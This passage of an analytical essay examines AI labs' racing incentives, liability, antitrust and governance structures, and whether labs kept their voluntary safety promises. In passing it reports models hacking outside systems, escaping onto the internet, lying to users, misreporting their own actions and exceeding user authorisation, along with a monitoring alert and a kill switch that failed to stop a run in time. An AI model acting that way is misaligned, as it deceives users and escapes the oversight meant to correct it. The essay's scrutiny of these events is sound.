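Private investors have also supplied a great deal of money. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, an analysis of the company's prospectus, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion before its stock market listing and had committed to roughly $800 billion of computing. By contrast, the British government's new scheme for buying AI research and development from start-ups is worth £100 million, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). The scheme isn't meant to build a frontier model, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of the gap.

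Pistor (2024) objects that private firms regularly use taxpayer-funded science without paying for it, citing the internet, which the US military developed before anyone commercialised it. Her point counts against the idea that only companies can invent things, but it doesn't show that a legislature would vote to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres.

Zuckerberg's argument is more political. In an August 2026 essay, quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Zuckerberg counters call to slow AI, says labs have incentive for safety*, he proposed "balance of power as the foundation of safety". If only one institution had superintelligent AI, nobody else could restrain it, whereas several rivals can restrain one another. This argument is serious, and it applies to governments as much as to companies. But a handful of developers provides little balance, and Ferguson declined to say whether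 four or five were enough. Rivals may also be better at restraining a company's power over people than at restraining an AI system that has escaped the company's control, and each additional frontier system is another that might escape.

Competition with China is another reason given for building frontier AI. Thomas (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development* that President Trump said in September that China would benefit from doubts about AI, and that Huang shares the view that regulation would handicap American firms against Chinese ones. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, quotes Huang's advice that AI companies should "run as fast as they can".

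Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director who studies Chinese AI, disputed the premise in her 2024 testimony to a Senate subcommittee (*Written testimony of Helen Toner*). She argued that China was far from ready to overtake the United States and was already regulating AI, and that well-targeted rules need not slow American firms down. Her testimony is two years old, but *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, an essay written after Amodei's call for a slowdown, still put China well behind the two leading American companies.

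*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the claim by advocates of racing that the contest to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as a person across the board) is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. It argues that racing increases risks that the racer also faces, that the benefits of winning may be smaller than they look, and that racing makes the opponent more likely to race. If these points are right, racing is a bad strategy even for a purely selfish country. And even if America does need to stay ahead of China, that doesn't mean American companies need to race each other, since a single national project could also compete with China.

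Amodei argues for taking part on the premise that many organisations can build powerful AI, so one company's abstention would not prevent it. Anthropic's strategy, which he calls a "race to the top", is to show that responsible practices are possible and then use market-like forces to spread them. He gives an example from recruitment in a November 2026 essay, which Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few such messages, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

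Setting an example probably works for practices that are easy to copy. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's presence also encourages others to race towards superintelligence, and that spreading the industry's best practices doesn't make up for this if even the best are woefully inadequate. He adds that a company can set an example from second place, as Amodei admits. So the argument is a much stronger reason for a careful company to be near the frontier than for it to push the frontier forward.

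### Do customers and courts reward safety?

On 15 September 2026, three days after Amodei called for the industry to slow down, Zuckerberg replied that every lab already had the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely. He argued that people won't want agents that don't do what they ask, so any lab that neglects alignment will fall behind, and that labs face "significant liability" if their models cause harm. He cited Meta as evidence, saying it had delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security and had not asked anyone else to wait. Mathur's *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* also reports that he wanted a larger and more diverse set of independent evaluators, which other labs could engage voluntarily as Meta did.

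Commercial incentives clearly favor safety in some cases. Fladgate reports that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra at the end of September, after testers found it was good at lying to users. Few people would pay for a model that lies to them, so OpenAI had a commercial reason as well as an ethical one to hold it back.

However, an agent can be perfectly aligned with its user and dangerous to everyone else. For example, someone who wants to break into a hospital's network wants an agent that does exactly as it is told. Customers also can't reward a developer for preventing a failure so rare that none of them has seen it, and they can't see internal deployment, where the work on self-improving AI happens. Zuckerberg responded to this last concern by saying that Meta had committed the "significant majority" of its computing power to serving people instead. That commitment is voluntary,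 and the rest of Meta's computing power could still run a very large research programme.

Meta also shows the limits of liability. A few weeks before Zuckerberg's post, the company agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle American states' claims that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children, without admitting wrongdoing. A settlement that large should make any company more careful, but it came after the alleged harm, and Meta could afford it. In the catastrophes that worry people most, payment would come too late and the company responsible would be unable to cover the damage.

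### A release that pays the company and costs everyone else

Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer is deciding whether to release a model. The release would be worth $15 billion to society, including $10 billion to the developer, but it has a 1% chance of causing $2 trillion of harm. The developer has $500 billion in total, so it can lose no more than that.

| Invented figures, in billions of dollars | Developer | Society |
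|---|---|---|
| Gain from the release | 10 | 15 |
| Loss if the disaster happens | 500 | 2,000 |
| Expected loss, at a 1% chance | 5 | 20 |
| Expected result | +5 | −5 |

The developer gains from a release that society should refuse. Economists call the part of the loss that falls on other people an externality. Even a careful, well-informed developer can agree with its critics that the chance of disaster is 1% and still want to go ahead. Society should refuse once the chance passes 0.75% (15 divided by 2,000), but the developer won't refuse until it passes 2% (10 divided by 500), so their interests conflict anywhere between the two.

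Making the developer legally liable for the whole $2 trillion wouldn't change its decision, because it still couldn't pay more than $500 billion. Compulsory insurance could. An insurer that covered the other $1.5 trillion would charge at least its expected payout of $15 billion. The developer would then face at least $20 billion in expected costs for a $10 billion gain, and would withhold the model. Any cover that brought the total the developer and insurer could pay above $1 trillion would be enough. The insurer could also lose money if the true chance was higher than 1%, so it would want to inspect the evidence before selling the policy.

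Real insurance would be messier, because it is hard to see who could pay a $2 trillion claim. If a government promised to cover the excess, the public would be carrying the risk again. Full cover would also make the developer slightly too cautious. The developer would refuse any release with more than a 0.5% chance of disaster, even though society would gain from one at 0.6%, because it doesn't collect the $5 billion that goes to other people. And insurance couldn't compensate anyone for human extinction. Liability and insurance seem worth having for large but survivable harms, and Toner asked Congress in 2024 to clarify how liability for AI should work. But these measures can't do everything Zuckerberg relies on them to do.

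The example also leaves out rivals. A developer that expects a competitor to release an equally dangerous model next month may decide that the world faces the 1% risk anyway and consider only its own profit, and its competitor can reason the same way.

### The racing model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this problem. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team then chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

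A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with no enmity doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, a team that cuts its safety level by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by about ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases the cut only adds ε to the chance of disaster, for an expected loss of ε/*n*. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = μ/(*en*). If μ is at least *en*, every team chooses total safety.

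The parameter μ measures how much skill counts relative to corner-cutting. When μ is 1 and enmity between teams is at its maximum, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, so the race ends in disaster half the time. Five teams each choose one fifth, which raises the risk to 80%. Halving enmity lowers the risk to 60% with five teams and to zero with two. Raising μ always makes the race safer.

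Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that information can raise the risk of disaster. In their model with two teams, maximum enmity and μ (the importance of skill relative to risk-taking) set at 2, both teams choose total safety if neither knows anything about capabilities. The chance of disaster is one in three if each team knows only its own capability, and five in twelve if each also knows its rival's. Knowing that it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, gives a team a reason to cut corners. More teams usually mean more danger, except when skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capabilities. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is unlikely to beat a large field.

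The model shows how sensible people could bring about a disaster that none of them wants, but its percentages depend on assumptions that don't describe the industry very well. In the model, one team wins everything, whereas today's developers share a market. Teams also choose their precautions once and can't respond to each other. The most important assumption is that safety only slows a team down. Zuckerberg in effect denies this when he claims that labs which neglect alignment will fall behind. He is probably right about some safety work, such as stopping an AI from lying to its users, and wrong about work that customers would never notice. The model also gives every team the same enmity, so it can't be used to test Amodei's claim that a particularly careful competitor improves the outcome.

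Economists have since built models in which firms watch each other and react. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can speed up, slow down or stop at any time, while safety research advances at a steady pace below the firms' top speed. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. The firms care only about profit, but they sometimes hold back without government intervention to protect their own future earnings. When the risk is high enough, restraint is the only stable outcome. When it is moderate, racing and restraint are both stable, and when it is low, the firms race.

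This supports Zuckerberg's position better than anything in his post, but "low" in this model means low compared with the firms' profits. Two evenly matched firms do better by pacing themselves than by racing only if the yearly hazard is at least (1 − *g*) × (α − β), where *g* is the speed of safety research as a share of the firms' top speed and α − β is the rate at which both firms' profits grow when they race side by side. To use invented figures again, if safety research moves at half of top speed and profits would grow by 10% a year, the threshold is 0.5 × 0.1, or a 5% hazard a year. If the hazard were 4%, the firms would rather race even if they trusted each other completely, but the public, which could lose far more than two companies' profits, would hardly accept a 4% chance of catastrophe every year.

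Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes restraint harder. If a firm can hide its internal models for a while before release, it can build a bigger lead before its rival responds, so it gains more by cheating. Armstrong and colleagues had suggested that it was safer for developers not to know each other's capabilities. The newer result seems more relevant now, since developers do react to each other's releases, and it gives a reason to disclose internal capabilities besides public curiosity.

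People playing such games do take risks to keep up. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of volunteers repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and paid more immediately, but it built up a risk to the player, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers concluded that players' appetite for risk, early habits, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind all drove unsafe choices. Each player bore their own risk, so the result doesn't depend on players passing the risk to others. But the researchers varied only the maximum risk and kept the competition constant, so the experiment can't show how much more safely people would have chosen without a rival.

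### Can a company's structure resist the profit motive?

Some developers say that they are not ordinary profit-seeking firms. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and a nonprofit board still controlled it in November 2023, when the directors fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being consistently candid with them. Staff threatened to resign in large numbers, and Microsoft, a major investor, objected. Altman returned within days, and two of the directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, left the board. Six months later they wrote in The Economist that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They reasoned that if any company could have governed itself while developing advanced AI safely, it would have been OpenAI (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*).

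That September, Toner told the Senate that developers need billions of dollars from investors and that talented researchers want to work wherever the most advanced research is happening. Because of these pressures, she said, even companies that are trying to do the right thing want to move as fast as they can. Some limit their safety work to what they can finish before the launch date, when they should set that date according to a clear safety standard.

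Two of the new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, published a reply. They wrote that the law firm WilmerHale had reviewed 30,000 documents, interviewed dozens of people, and concluded that worries about product safety or the pace of development did not cause the firing. Business Insider's *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors and defend Sam Altman* (2024) reports that they also cited a new safety committee and OpenAI's voluntary commitments to the White House.

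Toner and McCauley's argument doesn't really depend on this being a simple case of profit defeating safety, which it was not if WilmerHale was right. The board had the formal power to dismiss the chief executive but could not sustain the dismissal when staff and investors opposed it. Directors who had found a dangerous model would have faced the same staff and investors, though they might have persuaded more of them by pointing to a specific danger. The episode shows that formal power over a chief executive isn't enough, though one case at one company can't establish that no structure would ever work.

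In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. Its nonprofit kept control by appointing the directors. As part of the restructuring, OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that directors would consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, on questions of safety and security, which is a stronger commitment than public benefit corporations are required to make.

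Anthropic is also a Delaware public benefit corporation. Its directors have to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. They can therefore give up profit for safety without breaching their duty to shareholders, and the company warns investors in its prospectus that they may. But the law does little to make them do so. *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End* (Marquis, 2025) points out that Delaware sets no measurable standard for the public benefit, that companies must report on it only every two years and need not publish the report, and that only shareholders can sue, so someone injured by a model could not enforce the duty.

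Anthropic's more unusual protection is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust holds a special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. It can't dismiss Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, but a board majority presumably could. Anthropic's seven co-founders hold another special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so public investors can't outvote them even together.

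The trust's majority may be weaker than it sounds. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* describes a board of seven. The trust chooses three directors, and the shareholders, led by the founders, choose another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but only with the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control. Nasdaq normally requires this committee to be independent, but The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is using an exemption to appoint its president Daniela Amodei, a co-founder and Dario Amodei's sister, to it. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as also allowing the founders and employees, acting together, to overrule the trust.

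These arrangements should protect Anthropic from impatient shareholders, which matters now that it is listed, but they protect it much less from competitors. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic tells investors in the same prospectus that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI), and that it won't slow the frontier on its own. The trustees could question that plan and replace directors who refused to change it. But the public can't question the trustees, so the founders and trustees still decide privately what is safe enough.

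### Are rivals allowed to slow down together?

If no company will slow down alone, the obvious solution is for all of them to slow down together. Amodei proposed this in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026. He wanted independent evaluators with employee-like access inside every lab, then coordination among labs in democratic countries, and eventually some agreement with authoritarian governments. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis endorsed versions of the idea within hours.

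Competition law is an obstacle to a coordinated pause. Antitrust law exists largely to prevent rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, because customers usually end up paying more for less. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, had already warned in June that it might rule out such a pause. Amodei therefore asked the US government for a narrow waiver covering "certain kinds of safety conversations".

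Ferguson said, as a personal opinion, that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He thought they wanted barriers that would protect them from new competitors. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, made much the same complaint. By October the Trump administration was describing the request as an attempt to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

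The companies may not need a waiver just to talk. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for one. Antitrust experts pointed to earlier official guidance allowing competitors to share cybersecurity information. But sharing details of an attack is very different from agreeing on how fast to improve the next model. Judging by the racing models, rivals most need to agree on pace, which is also where they have the least legal protection.

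On 18 September, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the company leaders' public support for an AI slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, according to the Associated Press article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. Four executives can publicly hold the same opinion without having agreed to do anything, so the plaintiffs will need evidence beyond these statements. If the case gets far enough, they could obtain internal documents about what the companies discussed.

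Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable. A joint speed limit would let the leaders spend less while keeping their lead, and The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that heavy rules would stifle new companies that can't afford to comply. But a self-interested proposal can still be a good one: in the invented example above, society is $5 billion better off if the developer holds back, whatever its motive. It would make more sense to judge a proposed limit by its terms, including whether it covers the leaders' internal models, whether it spares firms well behind the frontier, and whether someone other than the companies sets and enforces it. Amodei wrote that regulation covering every American frontier company would be the most effective way to set the pace. Such regulation would also remove most of the need for a private agreement among rivals.

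### Licensing, a public project or a pause

Licensing would keep private developers but require official permission for the dangerous steps. Amodei moved towards this in June 2026 in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which proposed mandatory tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. In the invented example, a good licensing body would refuse the release at a 0.75% risk, without waiting for 2%. But it would have to estimate that risk using evidence that mostly belongs to the applicant. It could also end up serving the industry. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* cites the economist George Stigler's argument that industries generally acquire the regulation that governs them. And a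 licence that applied only to releases would not cover internal deployment.

A public project, national or international, would remove the commercial race within the area it covered. Armstrong and colleagues thought merging teams was the most helpful way to reduce the number of competitors. But the public would have to replace the capital that investors now provide, and Zuckerberg's worry about concentrated power is most convincing when one government owns the only frontier system. A national project might also turn a race between companies into one between armies. An international project would avoid that if the United States and China both joined, but Trump has dismissed the slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI, wins", and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold China back.

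A pause would give safety research more time, but society would forgo any medicines, cheaper services and scientific results the next models would have brought. It would not remove the danger from models that already exist. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* treats systems that are ahead of safety research as risky during a pause until the research catches up.

Verifying a pause would be difficult too. The New Indian Express compares it with the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but left out underground tests, which nobody could detect from a distance. From outside, a data centre training a new model looks the same as one answering users' questions. In *Racing to Ruin*, if firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, it is possible that neither ever stops, and this becomes certain if they also have little trust in each other's good sense.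 Musk expected research to continue during any slowdown while companies held new capabilities back from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. The most capable systems would then be used only inside the companies.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and improving quickly, but expect the speed at which people and organisations change to determine its effects. They would first reform institutions and strengthen society's resilience, which they consider the most neglected defence. In the invented example, if better-defended networks and hospitals halved the $2 trillion in damage, society's expected loss would fall to $10 billion and the release would be worth making. Those defences would also help against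 models from China, careless firms and anyone who ignored a pause. They would do much less against an irrecoverable loss of control, so that danger still requires a choice between competition, licensing, a public project and a pause.

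## Have the companies kept their own safety promises?

While governments leave frontier AI mainly to competing companies, most of the limits on those companies are their own promises. They have kept many of the easy ones. Their record on the more demanding ones is harder to judge, because companies have rewritten several and outsiders can check very little.

| Promise | Who made it | Deadline | Who checks |
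|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | 15 companies, plus Apple in 2024 | None | Nobody |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies at first, more later | Safety frameworks due by early 2025 | Nobody formally |
| Safety frameworks | Each developer | Set by the developer | Mostly the developer |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Six companies | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | Auditors the company hires, and its board |

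### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 the Biden administration secured eight commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined the following July. They promised, among other things, to have people inside and outside the company attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, to reward people who report vulnerabilities, and to publish reports on capabilities and safety. They intended to keep these promises until regulation covered the same issues.

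Two years later, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on what each had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed about 76% of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

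The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which had signed a year after most of the others, came last with 13%.

Some of these points were easy to earn. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps them advertise. Fourteen got full marks for labelling AI-made audio and images, many of them because they had no models that produce either. Meta got the child-protection point for working with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child exploitation there.

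Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, where eleven scored zero and the average was 17%. (Wang and colleagues also give a figure of 22.9%, but the company scores they describe average 17%.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public safety information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, because the researchers counted only what companies had published, and only one of the eight commitments required them to publish anything. A company could also earn points for things it would have done anyway, so the scores don't measure whether the commitments changed anyone's behaviour. The study is better evidence that nobody could tell whether the companies had kept their promises. The White House had set up no way to monitor the companies, and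 Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories of any future pledge report after six months on what they did about each item.

### The Seoul deadline

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France in early 2025. According to a UK government press release, each company would explain in its framework when a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable", and would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below that level.

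Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) reported in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that only twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025. At least four of the original 16 were therefore most of a year late. The British government had helped to organise the pledge but had no power to enforce it. In July 2025 the technology minister Feryal Clark told Parliament in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that the government expected all the signatories to stand by their agreements. She added that the UK's AI Security Institute, a state body that tests models, was discussing the frameworks with the major developers.

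Stelling and colleagues, who work at the non-profit SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could do much better using practices that already exist.

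The criteria come from a standard that one of the researchers helped write, and a company could reasonably dispute some of them. The researchers also scored what the frameworks contained, which may differ from what the companies do. Their most useful finding, which depends less on the scoring, is that most companies use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps such as pausing development. A company that has promised only to consider a pause can carry on without breaking its promise, as long as it considered pausing.

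Checking the firmer promises would require reviewers with access to the company. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) describes three approaches. A reviewer could assess compliance with each commitment as the company wrote it, which leaves a lot to interpretation. The company could instead translate its commitments into specific controls, as American firms do for their financial reporting, and the reviewer would test those. Or the reviewer could rate how well developed the company's processes are. Under the second approach, a promise to limit access to model weights might become a list of authorised staff that a manager checks every month, and a reviewer could compare the list with the computer logs.

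### System cards, government testing and computing power

Companies have usually published system cards for their main models, but people have argued over which releases need one and when. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling the release experimental, and published its model card about three weeks later. The next month OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Both explanations may have been sincere, but a company that decides what counts as a release, or as the frontier, can also decide when its promise applies. OpenAI later gave more notice. On 1 September 2026 it promised that Astra, the model that had caused its cybersecurity alarm in August, would launch with a system card, and it published a safety overview of the model, which it named GPT-6 Astra.

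Developers have been less consistent in giving governments access to models before release. Four agreed to do so at the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that three of them had not yet given the British institute this access by late April 2024. Most major developers provided it over the next two years. In September 2026, however, Anthropic chose not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the institute before release, which Fladgate describes as a first for a major model. Anthropic was not obliged to submit it. The decision prompted calls to give the institute legal powers, and it came in the same month that Amodei asked the industry to accept permanent outside evaluators.

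OpenAI did worse on its promise of computing power for safety research. In July 2023 it said it would spend four years giving 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control AI far more capable than people. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and Fortune reported that it had never received anything close to the promised share. The promise was better than most because it contained a number, but OpenAI set no yearly schedule, so it could have given the team very little in the first year and still claimed to be on course. It also had no duty to report its progress, and the public learned about the shortage from people who had left.

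### Sanders and the promises to stop

On 10 August 2026, Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, wrote to Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg, asking them to "stand by your words" and pause AI development (Sanders, 2026). He quoted a pledge from each company to stop, and cited the creation of new viruses with AI and the recent cases in which models from all three companies had escaped control. He wrote that if they did not act, he and his colleagues in the Senate would.

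The three pledges don't support Sanders's demand equally well. In 2023, Anthropic pledged to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety procedures could not keep up. It replaced that pledge in February 2026, and in a close race against a careless rival it now promises only to "strongly consider" pausing. Its worry about careful developers stopping alone is serious, but it knew it had competitors when it made the first promise. Sanders could fairly accuse the company of abandoning that promise, which is different from breaking the policy it had in August.

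In 2025, Meta pledged to stop development if it judged that a model had reached its "critical" threshold and it could not reduce the risk. Senator Sanders said that AI had reached "a critical threshold", citing a remark by the head of the CIA that AI models are "akin to digital nuclear weapons". But the pledge depended on Meta's own assessment, so a senator's opinion could not trigger it, even if well founded.

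His strongest case was against OpenAI. Three days earlier, OpenAI had announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. Under its framework, it must "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had changed this framework too. Under the 2023 version, it could not continue developing a model whose risk remained Critical after safeguards. The April 2025 version applies the thresholds to what a model can do, and the test for safeguards is whether they "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

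The 2025 rewrite also dropped persuasion from the dangers that the framework tracks, so OpenAI no longer had a persuasion threshold that could stop a release. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires a tracked danger to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Dropping persuasion has some logic under these criteria, because propaganda usually does its damage slowly. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion in other ways, such as restricting the use of its tools in political campaigns.

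None of the three companies had replied publicly when The Next Web published *Bernie Sanders told three AI CEOs to stop building* (2026) on the day of the letter. Four days later, Anthropic said it would not need to pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training. Altman wrote that the company had always promised to act if its models improved faster than it could make them safe, according to AFP's *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026).

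That sounds like an answer to Sanders, but he can hardly have prompted the pause. It lasted two weeks and was over when OpenAI announced it, so it must have started before he wrote. The Next Web also notes that more than 1,200 employees of leading developers had signed a petition asking Washington to help pace AI development, and that their reasoning conflicted with his. They thought no company could realistically slow down alone, whereas Sanders wanted each company to stop because it had said it would.

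### What OpenAI's pauses show

OpenAI has both written about slowing down and done it. After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, it paused reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) on its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September it paused again, for eleven days, after a model in training got onto the internet. On 28 September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October.

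These decisions cost money, and a company that cared only about appearances could have done something cheaper. OpenAI said in a 30 November essay that the September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it often had to make such decisions without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*.

OpenAI wrote the standard that applied to Astra, tested the model, and judged the result itself. On 7 August, it paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements and let the rest continue. On 1 September, four days after the large training run had resumed, OpenAI announced both that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. On a generous reading, OpenAI kept its promise exactly, since the framework requires a halt only until adequate safeguards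 are specified.

OpenAI did publish some evidence. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also ran tests, based on the Hugging Face incident, in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned task. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests and Astra never did. These are large improvements, but about one request in twelve in the cyberattack tests still got past Astra's own refusals, leaving OpenAI's other safeguards to catch it. OpenAI has not published the refusal rate it would consider sufficient.

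OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found Astra more likely in simulations than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (attacks made through software that the victim relies on). Both claims may be correct, because a model can behave well in one kind of test and badly in another. But anyone who read only the company's announcement would have been more reassured.

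The September incident allows a more direct check. In August, OpenAI had said that it aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. On 20 September the alert came after 15 minutes, within the target, but OpenAI did not stop the training run until about two and a half hours later. Fladgate reports that an automated kill switch had failed, so engineers had to stop the model by hand. OpenAI has since built a system that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Within six weeks, the company had set a standard, missed part of it, and disclosed enough for outsiders to see this. It also paused its most capable models and fixed the fault. That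 is roughly how self-regulation ought to work, although the public still depended on OpenAI to report the times accurately.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is probably the best evidence that its safety tests can stop a product. The company had planned to put the model in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex, but tests found that the model sometimes misreported what it had done and went beyond what users had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, so the decision is weaker evidence of what it would do with a model that was profitable, pleasant to use and dangerous to other people.

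But the day after OpenAI shelved the model, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A company naturally announces the models it holds back, but outsiders rarely hear about the doubtful ones it lets through. Without knowing about those, they can't tell whether OpenAI's safety standard is high or GPT-6.1 Astra was unusually bad. OpenAI could help by publishing the pass mark before each safety review and the result afterwards, whatever it was.

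OpenAI also said in August that it would revise the Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were theoretical, according to Axios. That is a good reason to update it, but OpenAI began the rewrite in the same month that a model first looked likely to reach the framework's top threshold.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign the accord.

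Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers. A company should have internal controls that monitor its models during training and deployment, including for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and should make sure the models don't hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team should check that the controls work, and so should an independent external auditor or evaluator. Finally, an independent board committee should receive reports from all of them and see that the company fixes any problems.

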